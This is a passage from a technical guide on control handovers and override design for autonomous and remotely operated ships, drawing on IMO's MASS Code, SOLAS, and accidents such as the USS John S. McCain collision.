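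The field run tested the whole sequence on the water, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. Five people took turns as the operator, three of whom had never driven a boat. The researchers raised the alert by hand, and GPT-5 took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run they describe in detail, it recognised the flag and proposed passing slowly down the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy. All five operators took control and brought the vessel safely to a dock.

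This shows that the parts work together on a real vessel, which was the researchers' aim, but not that the system made the takeovers safer, since nobody did the same task without it. Several operators did not understand whether the software was steering or only making suggestions, and found its text too long to read at that moment.

The conditions were also easier than those on a ship at sea. The system assumes that the vessel starts from rest and makes a single choice, with no later reassessment. A ship at 8 knots would travel more than 120 metres during a 30-second wait for an answer, and the image the model used would be out of date. The single camera covers only the view ahead, and the researchers did not test it at night, in rain or in glare. They suggest using a fast model that reassesses the scene repeatedly, and adding radar and other sensors. Newer models than those of 2025 would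 probably recognise more flags, but the other limits come from the design of the system around the model.

The tests also relied on models that run in remote data centres, which a ship could not reach if it lost its link. Semantic Lookout holds position when it receives no answer from a model, so it would then hold position every time, even beside a fire. The researchers propose smaller models that could run on board, and this seems essential for a crewless ship.

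## Transferring control step by step

Whichever fallback a ship uses, a person usually has to take control eventually. The transfer can go wrong even when everyone involved is trying to help. In 2017, the crew of a US destroyer lost track of which bridge station controlled the steering. The steering gear worked throughout, but the ship turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died.

In a cooperative handover, the party in control helps the new one take over. An override does not need that help, so it depends on different equipment.

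### The engine-room model

Ships have long had a smaller version of this problem, because on many of them an officer can control the engine directly from the bridge and an engineer can control it from the engine control room. SOLAS regulation II-1/31 governs the transfer between them, and New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* of 1989 contain much the same text. Only one location can control the engine remotely at a time, and an indicator at each location shows which one has control. The crew can transfer control between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the main machinery space or its control room.

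An officer on the bridge can therefore request control of the engine but cannot take it unilaterally. This makes sense because the engineers know whether the engine is fit to run and whether anyone is working on it. SOLAS also requires a way to prevent the ship's thrust from changing significantly during the transfer. If the remote control fails, the engine should keep its speed and direction until someone takes over locally.

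The MASS Code applies similar rules to a whole ship in paragraph 18.2.5. Two locations should not be able to control the ship at the same time, the ROC and the ship should both show where control is, and the transfer should cause no loss of control. The stations and the ship should be able to exchange and synchronise all necessary information, and a transfer should still be possible during a failure or emergency ashore. IMO does not specify which side should operate the switch.

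The engine-room rules are a good start, but they depend on two people on the same ship being able to telephone each other. A link to shore can fail between the request for control and the switch. Whoever takes control also needs to know far more than the engine's speed.

### Eight steps

IMO describes what a transfer should achieve and leaves the procedure to the company. A procedure that fits the Code could have eight steps:

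| Step | What happens | Provision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The holder asks someone to take control, or someone offers | 8.7.4: ample time to take over |
| Readiness check | The new holder checks the station, the link and their own workload | 18.2.4: operators know the state of the link and which systems they can control |
| Briefing | The old holder describes the situation | 18.2.5: exchange of all necessary information |
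| Acceptance | The new holder repeats the main points and agrees to take control | 14.2.2.3: situational awareness before taking responsibility for a watch |
| Switch | The ship stops accepting orders from the old station and starts accepting them from the new one | 18.2.5: never two locations, no loss of control |
| Confirmation | Both sides see the new location, and the new holder tests the controls | 18.2.5: location shown at both ends |
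| Release | The old holder stops standing by | 18.2.5: no loss of control |
| Log entry | The system records the time, the names and the functions transferred | 18.2.2: tamper-proof records |

The switch is the hardest step to engineer because two of IMO's conditions conflict. Nobody has control for a moment if the old station releases it before the new one takes it, and two locations have control if the order is reversed. Exchanging more messages over an unreliable link does not solve this, because the last message may always be lost and its sender cannot tell whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

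The practical solution is to make the switch on the ship. The ship's control system keeps a single record of the station whose orders it accepts, and changes that record in one operation. Both stations then display the ship's timestamped report instead of the last request they sent. The system also has to reject orders that the old station sent before the switch but that arrive afterward. With a 30-second delay, like the one in Kato's exercises, an old helm order could otherwise turn the rudder half a minute after its sender gave up control.

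The controls at the new station should match the ship's actual rudder angle and engine speed before the switch, or the ship will abruptly change to whatever settings the last user left there. The system can copy the current values to the new station, or block the switch until the person taking control has matched them.

The old holder releases control only after the new holder confirms having it, because the old holder is best able to take the ship back if something is wrong. To confirm this, the new holder should give a small helm order and watch the rudder indicator move. Until then, the old holder stays at the controls but does not use them.

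In the barge example, a remote operator had about 50 seconds to take over, which is not enough time to complete all eight steps at a normal pace. The briefing can shrink to one sentence, with the rest following after the switch, and the system can write the log automatically. Acceptance and confirmation should stay, since they take only a few seconds and establish who controls the ship.

### What the briefing should contain

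IMO does not list the "necessary information". At a minimum, the new holder needs the ship's position and the traffic around it, the state of its power and steering, what has failed, what the software was about to do, and who is on board. A remote operator passing the imaginary bulk carrier to the duty officer might say:

"The ship is two miles west of the headland, heading east at 12 knots. A tanker on the starboard bow will be closest in six minutes, and nothing else is within three miles. One generator is running, and the steering is on one pump. The port radar failed at ten past three, and the cause is unknown. The software was about to turn 20 degrees to starboard for the tanker but has not started. Four people are on board, all in the mess, and none are in the engine room."

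This takes about half a minute to say. The software's planned action is probably the easiest item to forget, because a planned turn does not yet show in the ship's heading. An officer who does not know about the turn may assume that the software had calculated that the present course was safe. It is also worth saying "cause unknown" when that is the case, since a guess tends to be treated as fact once someone has passed it on.

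The little evidence on written briefings suggests that they have to be very short. In the field run of *Foundation models on the bridge*, participants found a message of about 50 words too long. They were also often unsure when the software had detected the problem and what had happened since. The screen showed the elapsed time on the map below the camera picture, but participants who were watching the picture tended to miss it.

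The researchers recommend putting short phrases beside the hazard in the camera picture and always showing the current mode. They tested only five people in one scenario and did not try a shorter text for comparison, so the evidence is limited. Still, a spoken briefing leaves the listener's eyes free, so it seems sensible to speak the essentials and keep the details on a screen.

The two people also need a common language. IMO extends the SOLAS provisions on working language to ROCs and remote operators, which matters when a centre in one country serves crews from several others.

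Each type of failure requires some extra information. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) describes EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool, a method for identifying the scenarios in which a ROC has to intervene and what it must know in each. A company could turn the results into a briefing form for each scenario and have the ship's systems fill in most of it.

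### When command passes too

Control can pass to another person while the master stays the same. If command also passes to a ROC, within a ROC or between ROCs, the new master should, under paragraph 14.2.1.15, have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and be "fully familiar with the MASS and any ROC" before assuming responsibility. IMO sets nearly the same condition for a remote operator taking over a watch.

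Before any emergency, the company has to familiarise every master who might take command with every ship they might receive, because nobody can become fully familiar with a ship while it is on fire. In an emergency, the new master then has to learn only what has changed.

Control can also move before command does. If a fire starts ten minutes before the end of a shift, a fresh operator can take the helm at once while the old master stays in command until the new master has caught up. It may be better still to postpone the change of master. If a remote master falls ill, however, somebody has to take command quickly.

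Paragraph 14.2.1.15 does not cover command passing from a ROC to the ship, as when a master boards a crewless ship from a tug. This may be because the ISM Code already requires companies to familiarise people with new duties. However, a master normally joins a ship in port, with a predecessor there to show them round. A company would be wise to apply the same condition to handovers in both directions.

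### From software to a remote operator

Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote supervision, in which an operator watches and intervenes when necessary, from remote control, in which the operator steers in real time. The handover moves the ship from remote supervision to remote control. The operator may start it after assessing the data, or may wait until the software signals that help is needed.

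The software may also propose a manoeuvre. If the operator approves, the software carries it out and keeps control. If the operator rejects it, or the software has nothing to propose, the operator has to steer. The two outcomes can look alike on a screen for the first few seconds, and in the field run several participants could not tell who would move the rudder next. The display should therefore state this.

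Software should not treat silence as acceptance. Until the operator has explicitly taken control, the response deadline still applies.

### From a ROC to the crew

A remote operator who calls the duty officer has to keep control of the ship until the officer reaches the bridge. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters took about three minutes on average to get there. The officer can answer the call and listen to the briefing on the way, but should accept control only at the console, after looking out of the window and checking that the equipment works.

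The engine-room model suggests putting the switch for this transfer on the bridge. The officer knows whether the bridge is full of smoke, and the operator may not. After the transfer, the operator can still help by watching the traffic and calling the coastguard.

### From one ROC to another

When a ROC has a power cut or has to evacuate, its staff may be unable to brief the second centre. The second centre therefore needs a current copy of the essential information in advance, including the voyage plan, the known failures and the number of people on board. The ship can send this directly to both centres. The second centre's control stations also have to be fully compatible with the ship, as IMO says of all remote control stations.

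A whole fleet may need new operators at once. Suppose the second centre has one free operator, each handover takes three minutes, and ten ships are waiting. The last handover will not begin for 27 minutes, even if the operator can manage all ten ships. The centre should start with the ships whose response deadlines are shortest, and the others will have to rely on their software or fallbacks.

A cyberattack rules out a cooperative handover, because nobody can trust a briefing from a centre that intruders may control. The IMO says that communication with the centre should resume only after someone has ensured and validated its security.

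### From a ROC to a boarding team

Suppose a tug puts four people aboard a crewless ship whose remote steering has failed. They may never have seen the ship before, so it would be unwise to give them control of every function. They can probably steer from the local controls or release the anchor if someone explains how, and the ROC can keep the functions that still work remotely.

The briefing should begin on the tug because the team needs to know before boarding which spaces contain smoke, whether extinguishing gas might discharge, and which machines could start. IMO says that anyone boarding a MASS should receive fire-safety information. The onboard display showing where the ship is being controlled from must also make sense to people who don't know the ship. "Steering: controlled from shore" would make it clear to a tug's engineer not to touch the wheel yet, whereas "ROC 2 ACTIVE" would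 mean little to them.

### The whole ship or one function

The boarding team's case shows why transferring single functions is attractive. The team needs less explained to it, and the people who already understand the rest of the ship can keep running it. DNV's rules allow for this. According to Neurohr and colleagues, DNV's notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships treat navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately, each with its own mode of operation and control location. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* gives the possible locations as on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two.

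IMO's rule against control from several locations at the same time is best read as requiring one control location at a time for each function, which would allow step-by-step transfer. Read literally, the rule might seem to forbid such a transfer, but IMO also says that operators should know which systems they can control and from where, and it allows the crew and remote operators to share a watch.

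The drawback of transferring control step by step is that people have to remember who controls each function. If software, a ROC or the crew can each hold any of four functions, there are 81 ways to divide control of the ship. A company should permit only a few of these and practise them. The display also needs a separate line for each function, because a single light for the whole ship would be wrong as soon as someone transferred one function.

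When the time budget is short or nobody is sure what has failed, it is usually safer to transfer navigation as a whole, with steering and engine speed together. The captain of the destroyer tried to separate the two.

### The John S. McCain

The USS John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017, close to several other ships. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the engine controls moved to the lee helm, the seat next to the helmsman's. The crew accidentally moved the steering there as well, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

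| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm takes control of the steering, and the rudder returns to the centre |
| About 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 5:22:07 | The port propeller shaft slows, but the starboard shaft does not |
| 5:23:01 | The emergency steering station near the stern takes control |
| 5:23:16 | The helmsman's station takes control |
| 5:23:24 | The crew match the two throttles |
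| 5:23:27 | The stern station takes control again |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide |

The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to turn left when the rudder centred. The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the transfer had uncoupled the two throttles, and the lee helmsman slowed only one shaft. The other kept pushing the ship to the left for more than a minute. When the stern station took control for the last time, its rudder setting was 33 degrees left.

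The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, mainly blames poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists as a contributing factor the destroyer's use of backup manual steering mode, in which one station could take over the steering without any action by the other.

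*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's close reading of both investigations, adds that the normal mode required people at two stations to complete a transfer. The captain preferred the backup mode because he thought it connected more directly to the steering, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too. Their reason was plausible, but using the backup mode removed the acceptance step. Designers of MASS should therefore build acceptance into every mode used for ordinary handovers, including backup modes.

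Better procedures might also have helped. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, the written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and the design of the touch screens made mistakes more likely. The crew were also short of sleep, and some had trained on a ship with a different console, so the accident does not show how often a rested and well-trained crew would make the same mistake. However, the two helmsmen were sitting side by side and could look across at each other's hands, which an operator ashore cannot do.

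### How handovers fail

The simplest failure is that each side thinks the other has control. On the McCain, the helmsman knew he had lost the steering, but the lee helmsman did not know he had gained it. The first sign is usually an order that has no effect. This looks like a mechanical fault, and the McCain's crew treated it as one by calling out the emergency station. Before doing anything else, people at every station should check the control-location display and say aloud which functions they have.

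When settings differ between stations, the sign is an unordered change in the ship's motion at the moment of transfer. The new holder should check the actual rudder angle and shaft speeds as well as the positions of the controls. On the McCain, the bridge had shaft speed displays, but nobody noticed the mismatch in time.

A person may also accept control without understanding the situation. "OK" is a poor acceptance because it sounds the same whether or not the person understands. Someone who cannot repeat what the software was about to do is not ready to take control. If the new holder's first order reverses the software's last one, the previous holder should question it if there is time.

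In July 2006, the second officer of the cruise ship Crown Princess thought that the ship was turning too fast to port, switched off the automatic steering and took the wheel. Under manual steering the ship heeled by about 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured, according to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess, Atlantic Ocean Off Port Canaveral, Florida* (2008). The officer was qualified, was already on the bridge and took over deliberately, so neither distance nor a slow response can explain the accident.

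Finally, the link may fail partway through a transfer, for example when a crewless ship is passing from one ROC to another. If the second centre's link fails before the switch, the first centre keeps control. If it fails just after the switch, the ship accepts orders only from the second centre, which cannot send any. The warning sign is an acceptance with no confirmation after it.

The ship could wait ten seconds for the confirmation and, if none arrives, return control to the first centre. At 8 knots, it would travel about 40 metres in that time. Returning control works only if the first operator is still at the desk, which is another reason not to release them early. If the first link has failed too, the ship should follow its lost-link plan.

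### Handing control back

Returning control to the software is also a handover, though it is easy to treat it as a matter of letting go. The joystick on the research vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge* works in this way. The control system combines the software's order and the operator's:

thrust order = (1 − *α*) × software's order + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × joystick order

When *α* is 0, the vessel is in automatic mode, and when *α* is 1, only the joystick controls it. Moving the joystick raises *α* steadily to 1 over a set time. Once the operator has left the joystick idle for that same time, *α* starts to fall, and control gradually returns to the software.

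This is convenient on a five-metre boat. In an emergency on a ship, though, an operator might leave the joystick alone because the ship ought to drift, and the software would then start moving it again without anyone deciding that it should. If the operator reacts during the change, the operator and the software both steer. When *α* is one-third, for example, each order has a weight of two-thirds, so equal and opposite orders cancel out and the vessel does nothing. Shared steering is hard to reconcile with IMO's rule on one control location when the operator is ashore and the software is on board.

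A deliberate return of control to the software would use the same eight steps, with the person giving the briefing. But the software can accept only the kinds of facts its designers provided for. An operator may know that the rudder now sticks beyond 20 degrees, or that a lifeboat is somewhere astern, and have no way to enter either. In that case the operator should keep control of navigation, even if every sensor indicates that conditions are back within the software's ODD.

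Before returning a function, the operator should also check that the repaired equipment works and that the software's picture of the traffic agrees with the radar and cameras. IMO says systems should have time to reboot or reconfigure after maintenance. The ship has probably left its route, so the voyage plan may be out of date and the master may have to approve a new one first.

It is best to return functions one at a time, in open water and with the operator still watching. The operator's other ships should stay with a colleague during this period, because a fault repaired in a hurry may well come back.

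## Building the override

An override has to work even if the side in control is a frozen computer, an intruder or an officer who has passed out.

### What the equipment has to do

IMO's MASS Code says in paragraph 16.5 that people should be able to override the navigation software, or a remote navigation system, from the locations where they can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and fast enough for someone to take control immediately.

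*Foundation models on the bridge* quotes an earlier draft that required navigation systems to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted paragraph omits "at all times". This is an improvement, because an override must not work if it would start an engine with a technician inside, or if the person using it has broken into the ROC.

Simplicity is the easiest of the three conditions to meet. One movement should trigger the override, with no menu or password, and the control should be in the same place on every console. A remote operator can log in at the start of the watch instead of during the emergency.

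Making the override independent of the navigation computer is harder. Suppose the computer freezes while ordering 20 degrees of port rudder. Sending it a command to release the steering would do nothing, but a switch between the computer and the steering gear would block the order. A designer can check for independence by trying the override with the computer frozen, then turned off, then sending orders continuously.

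The US Coast Guard's rules for automated machinery, in eCFR's *Vital System Automation* (1988), define equipment as independent if it works "regardless of the state of operation, or failure, of other equipment". By this definition, an override from shore can be independent of the navigation software but not of the link that carries it. A second link helps only if it shares no antenna, power supply or network switch with the first.

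Under paragraph 10.7 of IMO's software principles, people should be able to check at any time what the software is doing, and to "adjust or override" its behaviour. Adjusting is useful because it is a smaller step than overriding. An operator who thinks the ship will pass too close to a yacht could tell the software to keep another half mile away and let it continue steering. If a full override is the only correction available, the operator has to either take control of the whole ship or do nothing.

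### Four kinds of override

| Design | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority switch | Disconnects the software and connects a console | Somebody then has to steer |
| Joystick that always wins | Takes control as soon as someone moves it | A sleeve or an elbow can move it too |
| Emergency stop | Stops the propulsion | The ship keeps moving and may not steer |
| Local controls | Let someone work the machine directly | The person usually cannot see outside |

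Conventional ships already have most of these. The current text of SOLAS, in Overheid.nl's *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (1974), requires an emergency stop on the bridge that is independent of the bridge's ordinary engine controls. People must be able to control the engine locally even if the remote controls fail, and to disconnect the bridge's steering controls from inside the steering-gear compartment. A failure in an automatic system must not prevent a manual override.

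The US rules in eCFR are more specific about the engine. Each propeller needs its own guarded stop control, physically separate from every other system. The local controls must be able to override all remote and automatic ones and be usable for long periods. For transferring control between locations, the Coast Guard refers to a section of the January 2020 rules of ABS, a classification society.

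An emergency stop is less useful on a ship than on a factory machine. Cutting the thrust also removes much of the rudder's effect, and a large ship may glide on for a mile or more. An emergency stop is useful when a ship is dragging its moorings off a quay or someone is in the water near its propeller. At full speed, turning is usually a better way to avoid a collision.

An override that "always wins" can be hard to achieve. *Foundation models on the bridge*, for example, calls its joystick a hard-priority override, but under the blending formula in the previous section the joystick takes over only gradually. If the software is ordering full ahead and the operator pulls the joystick to full astern, the vessel still gets half ahead at first.

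The blending avoids a jolt, and on a vessel moving at one knot the delay hardly matters. On a larger or faster ship, it would be better to cut off the software's order at once and limit how quickly the thrust changes. The operator would then have sole control from the first moment, even if the engine took a few seconds to respond.

DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* sorts functions into remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, which helps show where a ship needs an override. An officer using decision support is already steering and can ignore the software, but under supervised autonomy the officer has to take control from it.

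Sometimes no person can act in time. Arnaoot (2025), in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, gives the example of two vessels approaching head-on at 10 metres per second each. If they detect each other by laser at 100 metres, they have five seconds before they collide. Arnaoot proposes a second, simpler controller that monitors the main one. If the main controller stops sending data or its orders look dangerous, the second controller cuts the main one's power, takes the vessel to the nearest safe point and notifies the control station.

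Cutting the power to a computer is a crude but convincing way to make the override independent of it, since a computer without power cannot counteract the override. However, a simple program then has to assess a more capable one, and it may mistake an unusual but correct manoeuvre for a fault and cut the power halfway through. Designers should therefore let the simple program intervene only when the danger is close and unmistakable.

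### Ranking competing commands

The ship may receive orders from several sources at once. IMO says that navigation systems should work with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands, but gives no order of priority. A ranking for the engine and steering could look like this:

| Rank | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lock placed by someone working on the machine | Starting it could kill them |
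| 2 | Local controls | They need no network, and the person can see the machine |
| 3 | Bridge | The master is on board if anyone is |
| 4 | ROC | A person is supervising |
| 5 | Navigation software | It steers unless someone intervenes |
| 6 | Fallback program | It acts if no other source sends a valid order |

Several times a second, the ship's control system would check the list from the top and take commands from the first source with a valid claim. A claim is valid if it is recent and comes from an authenticated sender. If the link to the ROC fails, the ROC's claim expires, and control passes to the next source on the list with a valid claim.

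When someone on board claims control, they should keep it until they give it up. Otherwise, an officer who took the wheel from a remote operator would lose control again when they let go to pick up the telephone. Once the bridge has control, the ROC should be able to request it but not take it.

The ranking also decides which station gets control when two try to take it. On the John S. McCain, control of the steering changed three times in 26 seconds as the stern station and the helmsman took it from each other. Under a strict ranking, the stern station would have kept it. The ship might still have kept turning, since the stern station's rudder was set hard to port at the end.

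Strict ranking is dangerous if smoke overcomes everyone on the bridge, because the bridge still outranks the ROC and nobody ashore can take control to save the ship. A timer can solve this. The ROC requests control, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and anyone there can refuse by pressing a button. If nobody does so within a minute, the ROC takes over. At 12 knots, the ship travels about 370 metres in that minute, so the period should be shorter in narrow waters. Engine rooms already have something similar. Under the eCFR rules, an alarm sounds on the bridge of some highly automated ships if the engineer on watch stops responding to regular checks.

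The emergency stop is hard to rank because it gives no steering order. Anyone on board should be able to use it at any time. The ROC's stop should probably work only while the ROC or the software has control, since a remote operator who stopped the engine during the master's manoeuvre could cause the accident they were trying to prevent.

### Authority comes before understanding

A switch gives an operator control within a second or so, but the operator needs much longer to understand the situation. The designer has to decide what the ship does until then.

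Freezing the controls is simplest, but a ship with its rudder frozen at 10 degrees will go round in a circle. Holding the present heading is better in open water, but it is wrong if the software was halfway through a turn to avoid a trawler, because the override cancels the turn and puts the ship back on course for the trawler.

A third possibility is to let the software continue its manoeuvre until the operator gives a first order. This is safest if the software is right, but it doesn't help an operator who took control because the software was wrong. The console could therefore have two controls, one that takes over but lets the manoeuvre continue until the first order, and another that takes over and cancels the manoeuvre. If the software has crashed, either control should make an independent autopilot hold the heading.

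The vision-language system in *Foundation models on the bridge* similarly separates authority from readiness, since the operator can interrupt its cautious manoeuvre at any point but does not have to. This arrangement fits well with paragraph 16.5, which calls for an override that people can use immediately but does not imply that they should.

In the reverse arrangement, the software hands over control as it sounds the alarm, so people get full authority when they understand the situation least. The pilots of Air France flight 447 received control this way.

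### When the software was right

People can also override software that is doing the right thing. In July 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend as well. They obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

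Nobody seems to have measured how often ship operators make this kind of mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that it could be common. Suppose an operator notices 90% of the software's wrong decisions and mistakes 1% of its right ones for wrong. Over 100,000 encounters with other ships, the results would be:

| | Software wrong once in 1,000 | Software wrong once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 | 10 |
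| Overrides that correct them | 90 | 9 |
| Overrides of right decisions | 999 | 1,000 |

Even a careful operator would wrongly override the software 11 times for every correct override, or 111 times with the better software.

The operator can still have good reason to intervene, because most wrong overrides do no harm. There is usually more than one safe way past another ship. If every uncorrected software error led to a collision, the overrides in the first column would prevent more collisions than they caused as long as fewer than 9% of the wrong ones ended in a collision. For the better software in the second column, the limit is 0.9%, so keeping mistaken overrides harmless matters more as the software improves.

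A company can find out how its own operators perform by using the ship's logs after each override to simulate what the software would have done. This also corrects a bias in the evidence, since a needless override that ends safely leaves no accident to investigate and may even look like a success.

### Confirmation and limits

A hinged cover over the switch prevents accidental use, and lifting it takes a fraction of a second. Another remedy is a box asking "Are you sure?" before an operator can take control, but this would be hard to reconcile with the word "immediately", and people who see such boxes often learn to click them away.

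Checking the orders that follow makes more sense, and a display can do this without asking for confirmation. It could show the track the ship will take under the new order, together with the software's own plan. An operator can then spot a mistake, and one who is sure of the order loses no time. This would be a simple way to provide the "relevant feedback" that IMO asks for.

Engine controls already normally limit what people can order. Under the eCFR rules, an officer who pushes the bridge lever forward quickly must not be able to overload the engine, so the control system raises the power gradually. A similar limit on the rudder at high speed might have reduced the heel of the Crown Princess after its second officer took the wheel because the ship seemed to be turning too fast.

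An officer may need full rudder to miss a ferry, even if the turn injures some people on board. A limit on steering should therefore be soft. The lever could have a stop that takes extra force to push past, as some car accelerators do. Hard limits are best kept for orders that would be wrong in every situation, such as running a shaft so fast that it breaks.

### Shutdowns that save the engine

An engine's protective system can also override the people in charge of the ship. If the lubricating oil fails, it stops the engine before the bearings seize. This is sensible in mid-ocean, but a shutdown a few hundred metres from a bridge may lead to a collision that costs far more than a new engine. This happened in Baltimore in 2024, when the container ship Dali hit a bridge after its engine shut down automatically.

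SOLAS is meant to balance the two risks. For engine rooms that are sometimes unattended, it allows propulsion to shut down automatically only in cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. If the ship has an override, nobody should be able to operate it by accident, and a light or other visible signal must show when it is on. The Iranian Classification Society's rules for mobile drilling units have almost the same wording.

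On ships built since July 2004, SOLAS also requires the automation to warn the officer of the watch of a coming slowdown or shutdown in time to assess the ship's situation. The officer must have a chance to intervene, unless intervening would soon destroy the engine, for example during an overspeed.

The US rules are stricter about which shutdowns people can override:

| Cause of the shutdown | SOLAS | US rules |
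|---|---|---|
| Overspeed | Need not give the officer a chance to intervene | No override |
| Loss of lubricating oil pressure | Flag state may permit an override | No override |
| Other dangerous faults | Flag state may permit an override | Temporary override on the bridge, or override at the local controls |

The argument for the US position on lubrication is that an engine without oil will soon stop anyway, possibly after a crankcase explosion. But the ship may need only one more minute of thrust, and the oil may be fine and the sensor faulty, which are reasons to allow an override. A designer can deal with faulty sensors by fitting three and stopping the engine only if at least two indicate a loss of oil. If the loss is real, an override helps only if the engine will outlast the danger. The officer therefore needs estimates of how long each will last, and someone has to work out the engine's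 time in advance.

Designers can often avoid choosing between protecting machinery and keeping the ship moving. eCFR distinguishes a trip, which stops a machine, from a limit, which keeps it running within a safe range. The rules forbid an automatic trip that would cut the ship's propulsion if a limit would be a safe alternative. For example, if an overheating engine drops to half power, the ship can still steer.

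### With nobody in the engine room

When a conventional ship's engine room is unattended at night, an engineer is asleep nearby. SOLAS requires alarms in the engineers' cabins and public rooms, and a further alarm if nobody attends to the fault within a limited time. The officer on the bridge decides whether the ship can safely do without its engine, and an engineer can reach the engine within a few minutes.

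On a crewless ship, the navigator and the engineer are both ashore. The IMO applies the SOLAS machinery rules to autonomous ships and adds nothing on overriding shutdowns. However, it lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room for watchkeeping. By analogy, the remote operator responsible for navigation should hold the override, because that operator knows whether the ship is near a bridge it could hit. An engineer should advise on how long the machinery will last.

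The warning might come too late for this to work. If a pump failure gives the operator 15 seconds to respond and the operator needs 20, the engine will stop before anyone decides. The company could instead have the master decide in advance. When approving the voyage plan, the master could mark harbour entrances and bridges as places where the machinery should reduce power or delay a shutdown, if the rules allow it for that fault. Everywhere else, the engine's automatic protection would work as usual.

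With no crew aboard, an engine that breaks up injures nobody, which is a reason to let it run. But there is also nobody to fight a fire if the engine starts one.

The eCFR rules require someone to reset the system by hand after an automatic trip, which on a conventional ship gives an engineer a reason to look at the engine before restarting it. A remote reset removes that inspection. A designer who allows one should at least provide a camera and require the operator to check the oil level, temperature and pressure before the reset will work.

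Under SOLAS, if the engine controls fail, the engine keeps its speed until someone takes over locally. A crewless ship following this rule could continue at full speed until it hits something, so the failure should instead start a timer that ends in a fallback state.

### Locking out a remote start

An override must not be able to bypass the rule in paragraph 24.2.7 against remotely starting machinery that people on board are working on. IMO adds that workers should be able to isolate a system and verify the isolation before they begin.

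Anyone who can switch on an on-screen "maintenance mode" from shore can also switch it off, so technicians need a physical lock as well. In factories, each technician puts a personal padlock on the breaker or valve that supplies the machine and keeps the key. The machine cannot start until every technician has removed their lock. Before anyone reaches inside, someone presses the start button to confirm that the machine stays off.

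The lock has to act on the energy supply itself. The eCFR rules require local controls that can override automatic controls and interlocks where necessary, so using the override might remove a lockout that exists only as a software interlock. A starting-air valve padlocked shut blocks the air whatever commands the computers send. A large engine may need several locks, for fuel, starting air and electricity, as well as a shaft brake, because water flowing past a moving ship can turn the propeller.

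The interlock on an engine's turning gear is a good existing model. Engineers use the gear to rotate a stopped engine slowly during maintenance, and the US rules require an interlock that prevents both local and remote starting while the gear is engaged.

People who are not on board can also be in danger. In June 2025, the US Navy was testing small unmanned craft in California when a craft under tow overturned a support boat in Channel Islands Harbor, according to an official statement quoted by DefenseScoop. Someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*. The craft accelerated, and the support boat's captain ended up in the water, Reuters reported that August. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

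An anonymous source blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. Marine Link reports this claim, but it also reports that the unmanned craft was towing the support boat, which contradicts the official statement. The exact cause is therefore uncertain, but the accounts agree that the craft accelerated unexpectedly during a tow.

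Paragraph 24.2.7, read literally, would not have covered the accident even if the Code applied to naval craft, because the person at risk was on another boat. IMO does say remote operators should take account of other people during towing. A sensible company would go further and lock the propulsion before anyone passes a towline, sends down a diver or brings a small boat alongside. The tow's crew should hold the key or be able to see a light showing that the lock is on. If the tow might break in bad weather, they also need a quick way to release the lock.

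In another accident in July, one unmanned boat stalled, and while officials worked on the software problem, a second hit it at speed and passed over its deck. When one craft in a group stops unexpectedly, the others should slow down or keep clear until someone has found out why.

### Cutting off a compromised ROC

The second override a ship must refuse is one from a ROC under an intruder's control. IMO says the ship should accept data only from authenticated sources, but orders from an intruder at a real console with an operator's password would pass authentication.

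The separate mechanism for isolating the ROC should be on the ship, because an intruder in the ROC would control any switch there. The shipboard mechanism can drop the ROC from the list of valid sources altogether. The crew, if there is one, should be able to trigger it, and so should someone ashore who is outside the ROC and has a separate channel to the ship.

The power to cut off the ROC can itself be misused. An attacker who could not steer a fleet might instead cut every ship off from its operators. For a crewless ship, the company could require two people in different places to trigger the isolation together. This makes a false alarm less likely but slows the response to a real attack. Wrongly leaving a ship connected is the greater risk, because an intruder may be controlling it, whereas a wrongly isolated ship enters a fallback state. A fast response should probably matter more near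 land, where an intruder needs only minutes to do serious damage.

Arnaoot proposes a further defence, in which engineers could update the main controller over the link but could change the backup only by plugging into it on the vessel, behind a physical barrier. If an intruder rewrote the main software, the backup could still cut the main controller's power. But in the same design, remote operators can disengage any onboard control, and an intruder with an operator's access could presumably do so too. The backup protects the ship from a stolen console only if it can block the remote override once someone has isolated the ROC.

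After isolation, the ship may be on its own for some time. IMO says that if a security incident cuts off communication, the ship should be able to maintain its fallback state until secure control is possible again. Holding position against a current for three days uses fuel, which the designer has to allow for. A second ROC can take over only if it has its own credentials and the ship already holds them. If the two centres share a password system, the intruder may have both sets, and someone will then have to go out to the ship.

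## Handling a fire

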